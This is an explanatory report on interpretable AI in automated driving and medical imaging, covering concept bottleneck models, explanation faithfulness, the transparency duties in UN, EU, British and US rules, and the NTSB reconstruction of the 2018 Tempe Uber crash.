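# Interpretable AI in automated driving and medicine: why transparency is demanded, how it is audited and what it costs

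## What it means for a driving or medical AI system to be interpretable

An AI system is interpretable if a person can read the steps it takes between input and output. A self-driving car takes in a stream of sensor measurements and outputs steering and braking. A system for grading arthritis takes in a knee X-ray and outputs a grade. Either system can be accurate even if nobody can read its steps. Some developers therefore design readable steps into the system from the start, often as a layer of named properties such as "stopped vehicle ahead" or "joint space narrowed".

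### Two pipelines

For more than two decades, engineers mostly built driving systems as a chain of separate modules, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) collect raw data. A localisation layer combines the data with a map to work out where the vehicle is. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. Planning then produces a path, and control turns the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

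Reading a medical image follows a similar chain, although people have traditionally done most of the work. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example involving the knee. Radiologists record findings such as a narrowed joint space, bone spurs and calcification, and use them directly to assign the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which measures the severity of osteoarthritis. A clinician then decides on treatment.

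| Stage | Driving | Medicine | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Camera, radar and lidar data | X-ray or other scan | Whether the sensor or scanner worked |
| Intermediate representation | Detected objects and their expected movements | Findings, such as a bone spur | Whether the listed things are really there |
| Decision | Planned path | Diagnosis or grade | Whether it follows from the list |
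| Action | Steering, throttle, brakes | Treatment | Whether it carries out the decision |

An intermediate representation is whatever a system computes between raw input and final output. If people can read it, they can locate a fault. When a car brakes on an empty road, an engineer can check the log to see whether perception reported an object that was not there or the planner reacted badly to a correct list of objects. A radiologist who disagrees with a grade can check the findings in much the same way, and can do so before anyone acts on them. A car brakes too quickly for anyone to read the list of objects first, so inspection during driving has to be automatic, and people mostly inspect the log afterwards.

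An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with a single trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path or to controls. Tesla made this change with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, one network took over everything from camera input to vehicle controls and replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Training adjusts all parts of such a network together to reduce the error in its final output, so the network forms whatever internal quantities help it to drive. An engineer can print all of these quantities, but they have no names, and the network has no boundary between seeing and planning where the engineer could look for the fault. A network that goes straight from X-ray pixels to a grade has the same problem, because it gives a radiologist no separate finding on whether the joint space was too narrow.

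*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists this lack of interpretability among the significant challenges for end-to-end driving. Developers accept it because engineers cannot write rules for every situation on the road, and because separately built modules can be optimized for conflicting goals. For instance, a perception module may be optimized for detection scores that have little to do with good planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this problem as the origin of the end-to-end approach.

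Actual systems often fall between the two designs. The same survey finds that many influential end-to-end methods keep some structured intermediate representation, though people could not read every kind it lists. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a model that is trained end to end but also produces explicit objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo says one use for these outputs is checking safety during driving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says that "pure end-to-end systems" do not meet the company's safety bar. Axios points out that the industry standards Waymo wants also favour its own head start. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says the two companies' systems differ less than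 many believe, citing a Waymo research model that maps camera data directly to paths, objects and road elements.

If a network prints a list of objects next to its planned path, the list may be correct but have played no part in producing the path.

### The vocabulary, and where standards disagree

Standards bodies distinguish explainability from interpretability, but in different ways. The glossary of *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), published by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, quotes a definition of each. Explainability, as defined in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, is a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. Interpretability, as defined in the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-3, means that people can assign meanings to the system's elements or features, so it concerns what is inside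 the system rather than the account the system gives of its results.

The US standards institute NIST defines the terms differently. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did so and what the output means to the user. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term. Readers of a requirement that uses the word "interpretable" therefore need to check whose definition applies.

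"Black box" also has two senses. In the March 2025 draft of its specification, ISO/IEC distinguishes a closed box, where outsiders can obtain only the outputs, from an opaque box, which offers no inherent interpretability. The second sense is the one that matters for system design. People cannot follow how an opaque model gets from input to output, even with full access to it. If a company published every parameter of an opaque driving network, the network would no longer be a closed box, but people still could not follow how it works.

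A model is inherently interpretable if people can read the steps it computes with. According to the ISO/IEC draft, access to a model's parameters is not enough, because a decision process held in millions of them is not usually considered intelligible. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks no single definition can serve every field. She describes a spectrum, from models in which people understand how all the variables act together to models with only light constraints on their form.

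A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. A common form is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A heat map can show where in the image a network found its evidence without showing how the network used that evidence, so a radiologist who sees a knee joint highlighted learns little about why the network graded it as severe.

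The underlying issue is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the output. A model built to explain another can reproduce its outputs without being faithful. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice, in which one model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. A second model, built to explain the first, reproduces most of its predictions using race, which correlates with age and criminal history in the data. The second model therefore wrongly suggests that the first uses race. Rudin also argues that some error is unavoidable, because an explanation that matched the black box completely would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary.

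She concludes that high-stakes uses call for inherently interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, share that goal but treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights parts of the input. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. If a panel of doctors finds an explanation sensible, that is evidence only of its plausibility. Since no explanation is likely to be faithful for every input, they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of giving a yes or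 no. That standard seems more useful for a car or a scanner, because its explanations need to hold in the situations where it will be used.

A concept is a property that people have a name for, such as "close to cyclist", and that a model is trained or found to represent. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) adds that many data samples share a concept and that it bears directly on the task. The simplest formal version, from *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024), defines a concept as a variable that equals 1 if the property is associated with the input image and 0 otherwise.

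### The concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed set of named concepts and then computes its output from those predictions alone. The concept predictor g takes an input x, such as an image, and returns k numbers, one per concept. The label predictor f takes those k numbers and returns the output y, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

Researchers built models of this design for recognising faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. In 2020, Koh and colleagues named the design and generalised it with a method for converting almost any network. A developer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, then adds a training penalty that pushes each unit towards its concept. The training data must have concept labels as well as output labels, which is expensive, but the trained model needs only the input.

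Similar-looking designs lack the bottleneck. A network can predict the concepts and the output in parallel from the same input, but then editing a concept doesn't change the output. A network can also feed f both the concepts and the raw input. Editing a concept then does have an effect, but nobody can isolate it, because f may also get the same information from the raw input.

Developers could instead train an ordinary network and look for the concepts inside it afterwards, using a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from the network's internal values. Koh and colleagues tried this on bird photographs labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, it is unclear how to change the network's internal values to alter only that concept.

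Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two halves:

- **Independent.** The developer trains g to predict the concepts from x, and separately trains f to predict y from the true concept labels. In use, f receives g's predictions.
- **Sequential.** The developer trains g first, then trains f on the concept values that g predicts.
- **Joint.** The developer trains both at once to minimise the output error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses.

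Joint training becomes ordinary network training, without using concepts, as λ shrinks towards zero, and it approaches the sequential scheme as λ grows very large.

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but it tends to perform worse because of a mismatch. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) explains that f is trained on true concept values but receives estimated probabilities in use. Sequential training removes the mismatch. Joint training lets the concepts shift to suit the output, which can improve accuracy. In the bird task, the joint model misidentified about 20% of the test images, and the other two about 24%. But the shift is also a danger, because jointly trained concept values may carry information about the output beyond what the named concepts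 mean. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports signs of this problem, which researchers call leakage.

The developer must also choose whether to pass soft or hard values to f. A soft value is a probability, such as 0.4 for "stopped vehicle ahead". A hard value is 1 if the probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5, and 0 otherwise. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that hard values prevent leakage but reduce accuracy somewhat. It also describes a compromise in which the developer draws many random sets of 0s and 1s using the soft values as probabilities, runs f on each set, and averages the results.

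### A worked example with one intervention

Suppose a toy driving model has three concepts: a stopped vehicle ahead (c₁), a pedestrian beside the lane (c₂) and a free lane next to the car (c₃). The label predictor is linear and computes a braking score:

s = 0.2 + 0.7c₁ + 0.4c₂ − 0.3c₃

The car brakes if s is above 0.5. For one camera image, g returns the soft values 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The image contains a stopped lorry, so the first value, c₁, should be 1 rather than 0.4. A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputes the output. Here a person sets c₁ to 1 and leaves the other two values unchanged.

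| Term | Predicted value | Adds to score | Value after correction | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 0.20 | | 0.20 |
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Pedestrian beside lane | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Next lane free | 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.8 | −0.24 |
| **Braking score** | | **0.36** | | **0.78** |

The car drives on before the correction and brakes after it. With a linear f, the effect of an intervention is always the concept's weight times the size of the correction, here 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The person also learns that the error was in the perception of the lorry and that the rule for braking was sound.

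With hard values the same image gives 0, 0 and 1. The score is −0.1 before the correction and 0.6 after it, so the decisions are the same as with soft values. On other images they can differ. If g returned 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the soft score would be 0.665 and the car would brake because two values are moderately high. Rounding would discard that information by turning all three values into 0, so the score would be 0.2 and the car would drive on.

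Interventions are less simple in some real models. Koh and colleagues connected f to raw scores, not probabilities, in their sequential and joint bird classifiers, and a raw score has no natural value for "true". They set it to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data if the concept was present, and to the 5th if it was absent. Interventions can also make predictions slightly worse, as happened when they inserted the true concept values in a knee X-ray model whose joint training had given concept accuracy too little weight. The person corrects the value of the named concept, but f may have learned to use that number for something else.

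An intervention changes a value inside the model, so its result shows how the model behaves. Koh and colleagues imagine a concept for swelling that correlates strongly with the arthritis grade. Correcting that value could make the predicted grade more accurate, even though causing or curing the swelling in the patient would not affect the arthritis. A clinician would therefore be wrong to treat "without the swelling, the grade would be lower" as medical advice.

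### Audits and safety cases

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, preferably by people who did not build it, with a record of the evidence. NIST expects explainable systems to be easier to audit, debug and monitor.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Costa de Araujo and colleagues use the definition by the safety engineers Kelly and Weaver, which calls for a "clear, comprehensive and defensible" argument tied to a particular context. A safety case for a system that recognises roadworks on motorways would not cover the same system on city streets.

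## What the rules for vehicles and medical devices require

Rules can promote transparency by requiring a model whose steps people can read, outputs that users can interpret, or records that investigators can examine later. They can also leave the design to the developer and require only proof that the system is safe. The main binding rules for automated driving require records and proof of safety. For medical AI, the EU will also require outputs that clinicians can interpret. Only a non-binding recommendation on driving calls for a readable model.

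### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules have two corresponding texts because the forum works under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles without needing an authority's approval before sale.

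In early December 2026, Regulation 185 still had no legal force. The United Nations (2026) notified the 1958 treaty's members of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force the same day. It still won't apply in a country that has objected or given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date. The treaty's timetable for Regulation 185 is consistent with the UK government's expectation of early 2027, given in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), but not with UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

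Global Technical Regulation 26 needs no such waiting period, but it binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, members of the 1998 treaty should start a national process to incorporate some or all of the text, and a country that cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, and expects it to matter there mainly as a voluntary benchmark for manufacturers and regulators. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

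### What a manufacturer has to produce

The four main parts of the UN texts are a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a data recorder. Sidley describes each as it stood in the January 2026 draft.

A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to find and control risks while its vehicles are being developed, produced and driven. The draft called for regular independent audits of this system, both internal and external. These audits cover the organisation more than the model. For example, an auditor who understands nothing inside a driving network could still check that the company repeats its safety tests each time it retrains the network.

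The draft centres on the safety case, which has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk within a defined set of conditions, such as the road types, weather and speeds the manufacturer designed it for. The general standard, which the Department for Transport quotes, is that the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver".

One of the draft's specific provisions comes close to requiring an intermediate representation, such as a list of detected objects that somebody can check. The system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" that matter for driving. But Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical performance requirements and mandated no particular technology. A manufacturer could presumably show that its system detects pedestrians from the way the car behaves around them, even if the network never produces anything labelled "pedestrian".

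Much of the evidence is about how the vehicle behaves. Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and real-road driving, and show that their simulations are credible. Authorities can then ask for demonstrations or further tests. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN negotiations, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

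Both industry and consumer groups see weaknesses in this approach. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and their suppliers in the United States, supported adopting the global text but objected that nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful" standard and that the draft did not specify how many test scenarios are enough. Consumer Reports (2026) warned that a safety case could become a manufacturer's unreviewed statement about itself, particularly under self-certification, as in the United States, and asked for independent assessment. The draft did require an independent review of the safety case, but according to the Alliance it left open whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wanted internal reviewers to qualify.

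These gaps matter most for an opaque model. If nobody can read the model's steps, a reviewer has to judge the system almost entirely by how it behaves in tests, and so needs to know how many tests are enough and who has checked them. A reviewer of a readable model faces the same uncertainty, but can also check its steps for errors that the tests missed.

Once vehicles are on the road, in-service monitoring requires manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical events, report significant ones soon afterwards, and submit periodic reports on broader trends. They must also investigate what happened and use the findings to update their list of hazards. The Alliance says the information required includes "root cause determinations". Of all the UN requirements, these probably put the most pressure on developers to build readable systems. After a crash, the maker of a modular system can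 look up which module failed, while the maker of an end-to-end network might have to replay the scene many times with small changes to find out what the network responded to. The rules allow either method, but replaying scenes takes more work and may leave the cause uncertain.

### What the data recorder stores

The draft also required a tamper-protected recorder for safety-related data. The manufacturer has to supply the data in a standard format, along with any information needed to interpret it. UN News confirms that the adopted rules include such a recorder.

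Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe what it is for. They advised the UK government on the specification for the transport research company TRL, about a year before the UN adopted the final text. The recorder logs the time of certain events:

- the automated system takes or gives up control;
- the system asks a person to take over;
- the system starts an emergency manoeuvre or falls back to a safe stop;
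- the vehicle collides with something;
- a sensor or another part of the system fails severely.

Some of these events also trigger a more detailed recording of how the situation developed, including the state of the system and its surroundings. Ordinary crash recorders usually store data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they can miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The new recorder should capture these collisions too.

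Chen and Hynd expect these data to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?" The log would show, for example, that the system was in control and braked half a second before it hit a cyclist, which could settle who is legally responsible. It would not necessarily show why the system braked so late. A developer who wants that information has to choose to record the model's intermediate representation too, and that representation has to be one people can read.

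### Whether the UN texts regulate AI

The draft global text included a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a December 2025 paper in which the international associations of car makers and parts suppliers discussed how to clarify this statement. The statement was not a design rule, because the draft required no specific technology.

A separate guidance document will explain how to apply both texts and what evidence to provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the May draft, which offers explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations". The draft covers subjects such as safety management, test environments and safety cases. The forum could adopt the document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Because the document adds no obligations,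 it could not require a readable model as part of the safety case.

Governments have begun to discuss whether end-to-end driving needs requirements beyond these. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Japan credits end-to-end systems with flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. It is concerned that people have limited insight into the systems' decisions, that the systems' behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes that governments identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amending the rules.

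The group in charge of the second phase of the rules will hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, and the GlobalAutoRegs agenda for it includes end-to-end systems. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, which its mandate requires to be performance-based and technology-neutral. That makes a ban on opaque networks unlikely. A rule that every manufacturer must be able to reconstruct the cause of a crash would fit the mandate better, but it would still favour systems with readable steps.

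The Netherlands has proposed a different approach, in which manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside their safety management system. It would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need special tests for AI products or a new approval for each model update. But because the proposal regulates AI through a company's processes, an auditor might see excellent records of how the company trained a network and still be unable to follow how the network reaches its outputs.

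Another UN group is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, the draft lists insufficient documentation and traceability as a risk throughout a system's life. The group plans to submit the document formally in June 2027. At a January 2026 meeting, Canada's representative welcomed the work but cautioned against treating the field as ready for regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*.

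### European and British law on automated vehicles

The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving their driving systems, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Its general approach resembles that of the UN texts. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept, audit its safety management system and carry out tests. The manufacturer reports on the vehicles once they are in service, but the regulation does not require it to use a readable model.

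The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, affects vehicles only through this kind of sector law. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under an EU law listed in Annex I. But vehicle law is listed in Section B of that annex, and Article 2 exempts AI in Section B products from nearly all of the Act's duties, including those on transparency and human oversight. Under Article 109, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for automated vehicles. A car maker therefore has no direct duty under the Act to make a driving network's outputs interpretable, although a future version of Regulation 2022/1426 could impose such a duty.

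In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The Department for Transport published ten draft principles for consultation in June 2026. They describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with emergency services. One is that a vehicle should behave predictably, in ways other road users understand. A careful system could do this even if its workings were opaque.

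During an earlier round of evidence, some respondents named transparent decision-making as a behaviour specific to automated vehicles. The department considered a principle on explainability but left it out because it thinks other parts of the regulatory framework can deal with the subject better. Explainability could still be required elsewhere, but the principles for authorising a vehicle will not cover it unless the consultation changes the draft.

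### Technical standards and the case for readable models

Car makers also rely on international standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a chip failure that stops the brakes from responding. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by limits in what a system can perceive or do, such as when a neural network misses a stopped lorry even though every component is working as designed. Applied to machine learning, the two standards call for developers to analyse both kinds of hazard, reduce the risk and test the result, but neither limits them to interpretable models.

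A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI directly. According to *Road vehicles*, from the British standards body BSI, it describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to object detection. An object detector is a convenient example because it labels what it detects, and an engineer can check those labels against what is on the road. If a network produces only a path, the engineer has fewer outputs to set safety requirements for.

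In 2025, the ITF went further than any of these texts and recommended that AI models in automated vehicles be explainable and interpretable by design. Its glossary defines these terms to cover both the elements inside a system and the explanation of its results, so a network that just displays a list of objects beside its planned path would only partly meet the recommendation.

The recommendation came from an expert roundtable and has no legal force. Its supporters can argue that a safety case is easier to review, and an accident easier to investigate, if the developer has built in readable steps from the start. Such steps are hard to add once a network is finished. Regulators who prefer technology-neutral rules can reasonably answer that the public needs safe vehicles and a readable design is only one way to get them. A design rule would keep an opaque system off the road even if it turned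 out to be safer. The UN texts are technology-neutral for now, but Japan's paper shows that at least one government doubts whether this is enough for end-to-end systems.

### Medical devices under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies much more directly to medicine than to vehicles. EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a risk class that requires assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. If such software uses AI, the Act generally treats it as high-risk. A system that grades arthritis from knee X-rays would normally count as high-risk.

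Article 13 requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. For the arthritis system, this means a hospital or clinic. Manufacturers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. Where applicable, the instructions must help users interpret the output and describe any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining that output.

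Article 13 has a stronger and a weaker reading. Advocates of inherent interpretability can support the stronger one by pointing out that the duty concerns how the manufacturer designs and develops the system, so a heat map added at the end may not be enough. But it is the output that users must be able to interpret, and the phrase "where applicable" suggests that some systems may have no explanatory capability to describe. The weaker reading seems closer to the text. A manufacturer could probably comply with an opaque network that outputs a well-tested grade and a measure of its certainty, and comes with clear instructions on when not to trust it.

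Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and notice when something is going wrong;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated results;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of the available interpretation tools;
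- disregard or override the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

A concept bottleneck model would support several of these abilities, because a radiologist could check its findings before accepting the grade. But the Act does not require that design, and a radiologist can also override an opaque system after looking at the X-ray. Article 14 still gives an auditor a reason to test explanations for faithfulness. A heat map makes correct interpretation harder if it highlights the joint space when the network relied on a marker in the corner of the image.

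Article 12 of the Act also requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The manufacturer must explain the system's general logic and main design choices in the technical documentation. From a description of general logic, an assessor can learn that a network takes in an X-ray and optimises agreement with radiologists' grades, but cannot trace how the network graded a particular knee.

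None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but a 2026 amendment moved it to 2 August 2028. The Act was originally designed to apply the duties through the existing approval process for devices. The notified body would check the AI requirements when it assesses the device, and the manufacturer could keep a single set of documents for both laws. Until the duties apply, manufacturers have to comply with device law, which mainly requires them to prove safety and performance by managing risks, validating their software and providing clinical evidence that the device works.

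The Act gives patients only a limited right to an explanation. Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers only systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A medical device that is high-risk because of device law is covered only if its use is also on that list, which includes emergency patient triage but not grading X-rays. Where the right applies, the organisation that made the decision provides the explanation, which need not describe the steps inside the model.

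### US rules for medical software

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients, from medical device regulation. To qualify, the software must work with medical information and offer recommendations to a professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

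The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, last revised in January 2026. The conditions are law, but the guidance does not bind manufacturers. The FDA recommends that developers describe the program's purpose, its intended users and patients, the logic of the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The description should be in plain language, even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. The FDA also recommends that the program show the information about the patient that matters for the recommendation and flag anything relevant that is missing.

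Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys are working poorly. If it shows the kidney test result and the dosing guideline it used, a doctor can check both and reach an independent conclusion. If it only displays "reduce dose: 92%", the doctor has nothing to check. The exemption gives developers a reason to make the basis for a recommendation readable, although it does not require every calculation to be readable. Urgent decisions pose a problem because a doctor may not have time to review anything.

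But the law excludes from this exemption any program intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, however well its output is explained. An arthritis grader with a perfectly readable concept bottleneck would still be a medical device, as would an opaque one. The manufacturer of either would have to satisfy the FDA's ordinary requirements, which centre on evidence of safety and effectiveness for the intended use. A readable model may help the manufacturer find errors before applying, but it does not replace that evidence.

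In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published voluntary transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage manufacturers to give each audience the information it needs about a device's intended use, development, performance and limits. This includes the device's logic when it is available, which the principles accept will not always be the case. They also advise manufacturers to consider when and how users will see the information, since a warning deep in a manual is of little use to a radiologist who is reading scans.

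### Duties and legal force

| Text | What it requires or recommends | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Proof of safety and records | Not in force; objection period ends in late January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Proof of safety and records | Binding only through national law |
| UN guidance document | Explanation of the two UN texts | Draft; creates no new duties |
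| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Proof of safety and records | Binding for EU approval of fully automated vehicles |
| British safety principles | Safe behaviour; no principle on explainability | Consultation draft |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Methods for showing safety | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| ITF recommendation | Models explainable and interpretable by design | None |
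| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | Records, interpretable outputs and human oversight | Apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028; reach vehicles only through sector law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of certain decisions to the people affected | Covers only uses in Annex III, so most medical devices fall outside it |
| US exemption for decision support | A basis that clinicians can review | Binding condition for the exemption; excludes image analysis |
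| FDA guidance on decision support | Plain-language account of logic, data and validation | Not binding |
| Transparency principles for machine-learning devices | Information for users, including logic when available | Voluntary |

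## Why investigators, engineers and clinicians ask to see the intermediate steps

Most of the rules allow opaque models. The demand for readable steps comes more from people who have to explain a crash, repair a model or treat a patient. They usually argue from a few well-documented failures. Their critics answer that patients and road users need proof that a system works, whether or not anyone can read its steps.

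### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's modular driving system recorded what its modules computed. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the data from Uber and reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

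| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
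| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert and plan to slow gradually |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from where objects of that type usually go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept discarding the positions that would have shown this.

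A correct classification might not have been enough either. The system did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk had a destination. To predict that one would cross, it had to classify the person continuously as a pedestrian and observe their speed, and it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

The log showed a separate problem with braking. Uber was worried about false alarms, so when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited one second to check the hazard or let the human operator take over. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. In this crash, it was too late, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

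The NTSB could conclude from these records that the sensors had detected the woman in time and that the failures came later, in classification, prediction and the braking rules. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay. When the company simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The newer software differed in several ways, so the simulation can't show how much each change contributed.

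Investigators could explain only part of the crash from the log. Video from inside the car and phone records showed that the operator had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, and it criticised Uber's poor supervision of its operators. The log also did not show why the system mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Investigators could locate that error in the perception module, but they could not trace it further back than the recorded label.

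### What an end-to-end network would have left

If an end-to-end network had driven the same car, a recorder could still have stored the sensor data, the car's speed, each planned path and the moment the operator took the wheel. Investigators would have seen the late plan to steer around something. But they would have had classifications and predicted paths to examine only if the developer had trained the network to produce them. Even then, they would have needed evidence that the network used them to plan.

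Without those records, investigators would have struggled to establish whether the system had detected the woman. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, so they could reasonably have blamed the darkness. Raw radar and lidar data would have shown that the sensors picked her up earlier, but not whether the network used those signals.

Investigators could instead have replayed the drive with the bicycle removed or a crosswalk added. They might have learned that the network brakes for pedestrians unless they are pushing bicycles, which would have been enough to guide retraining. But they would have had to guess which changes to try, and the edited scenes might have differed from real ones in ways that also affected the network.

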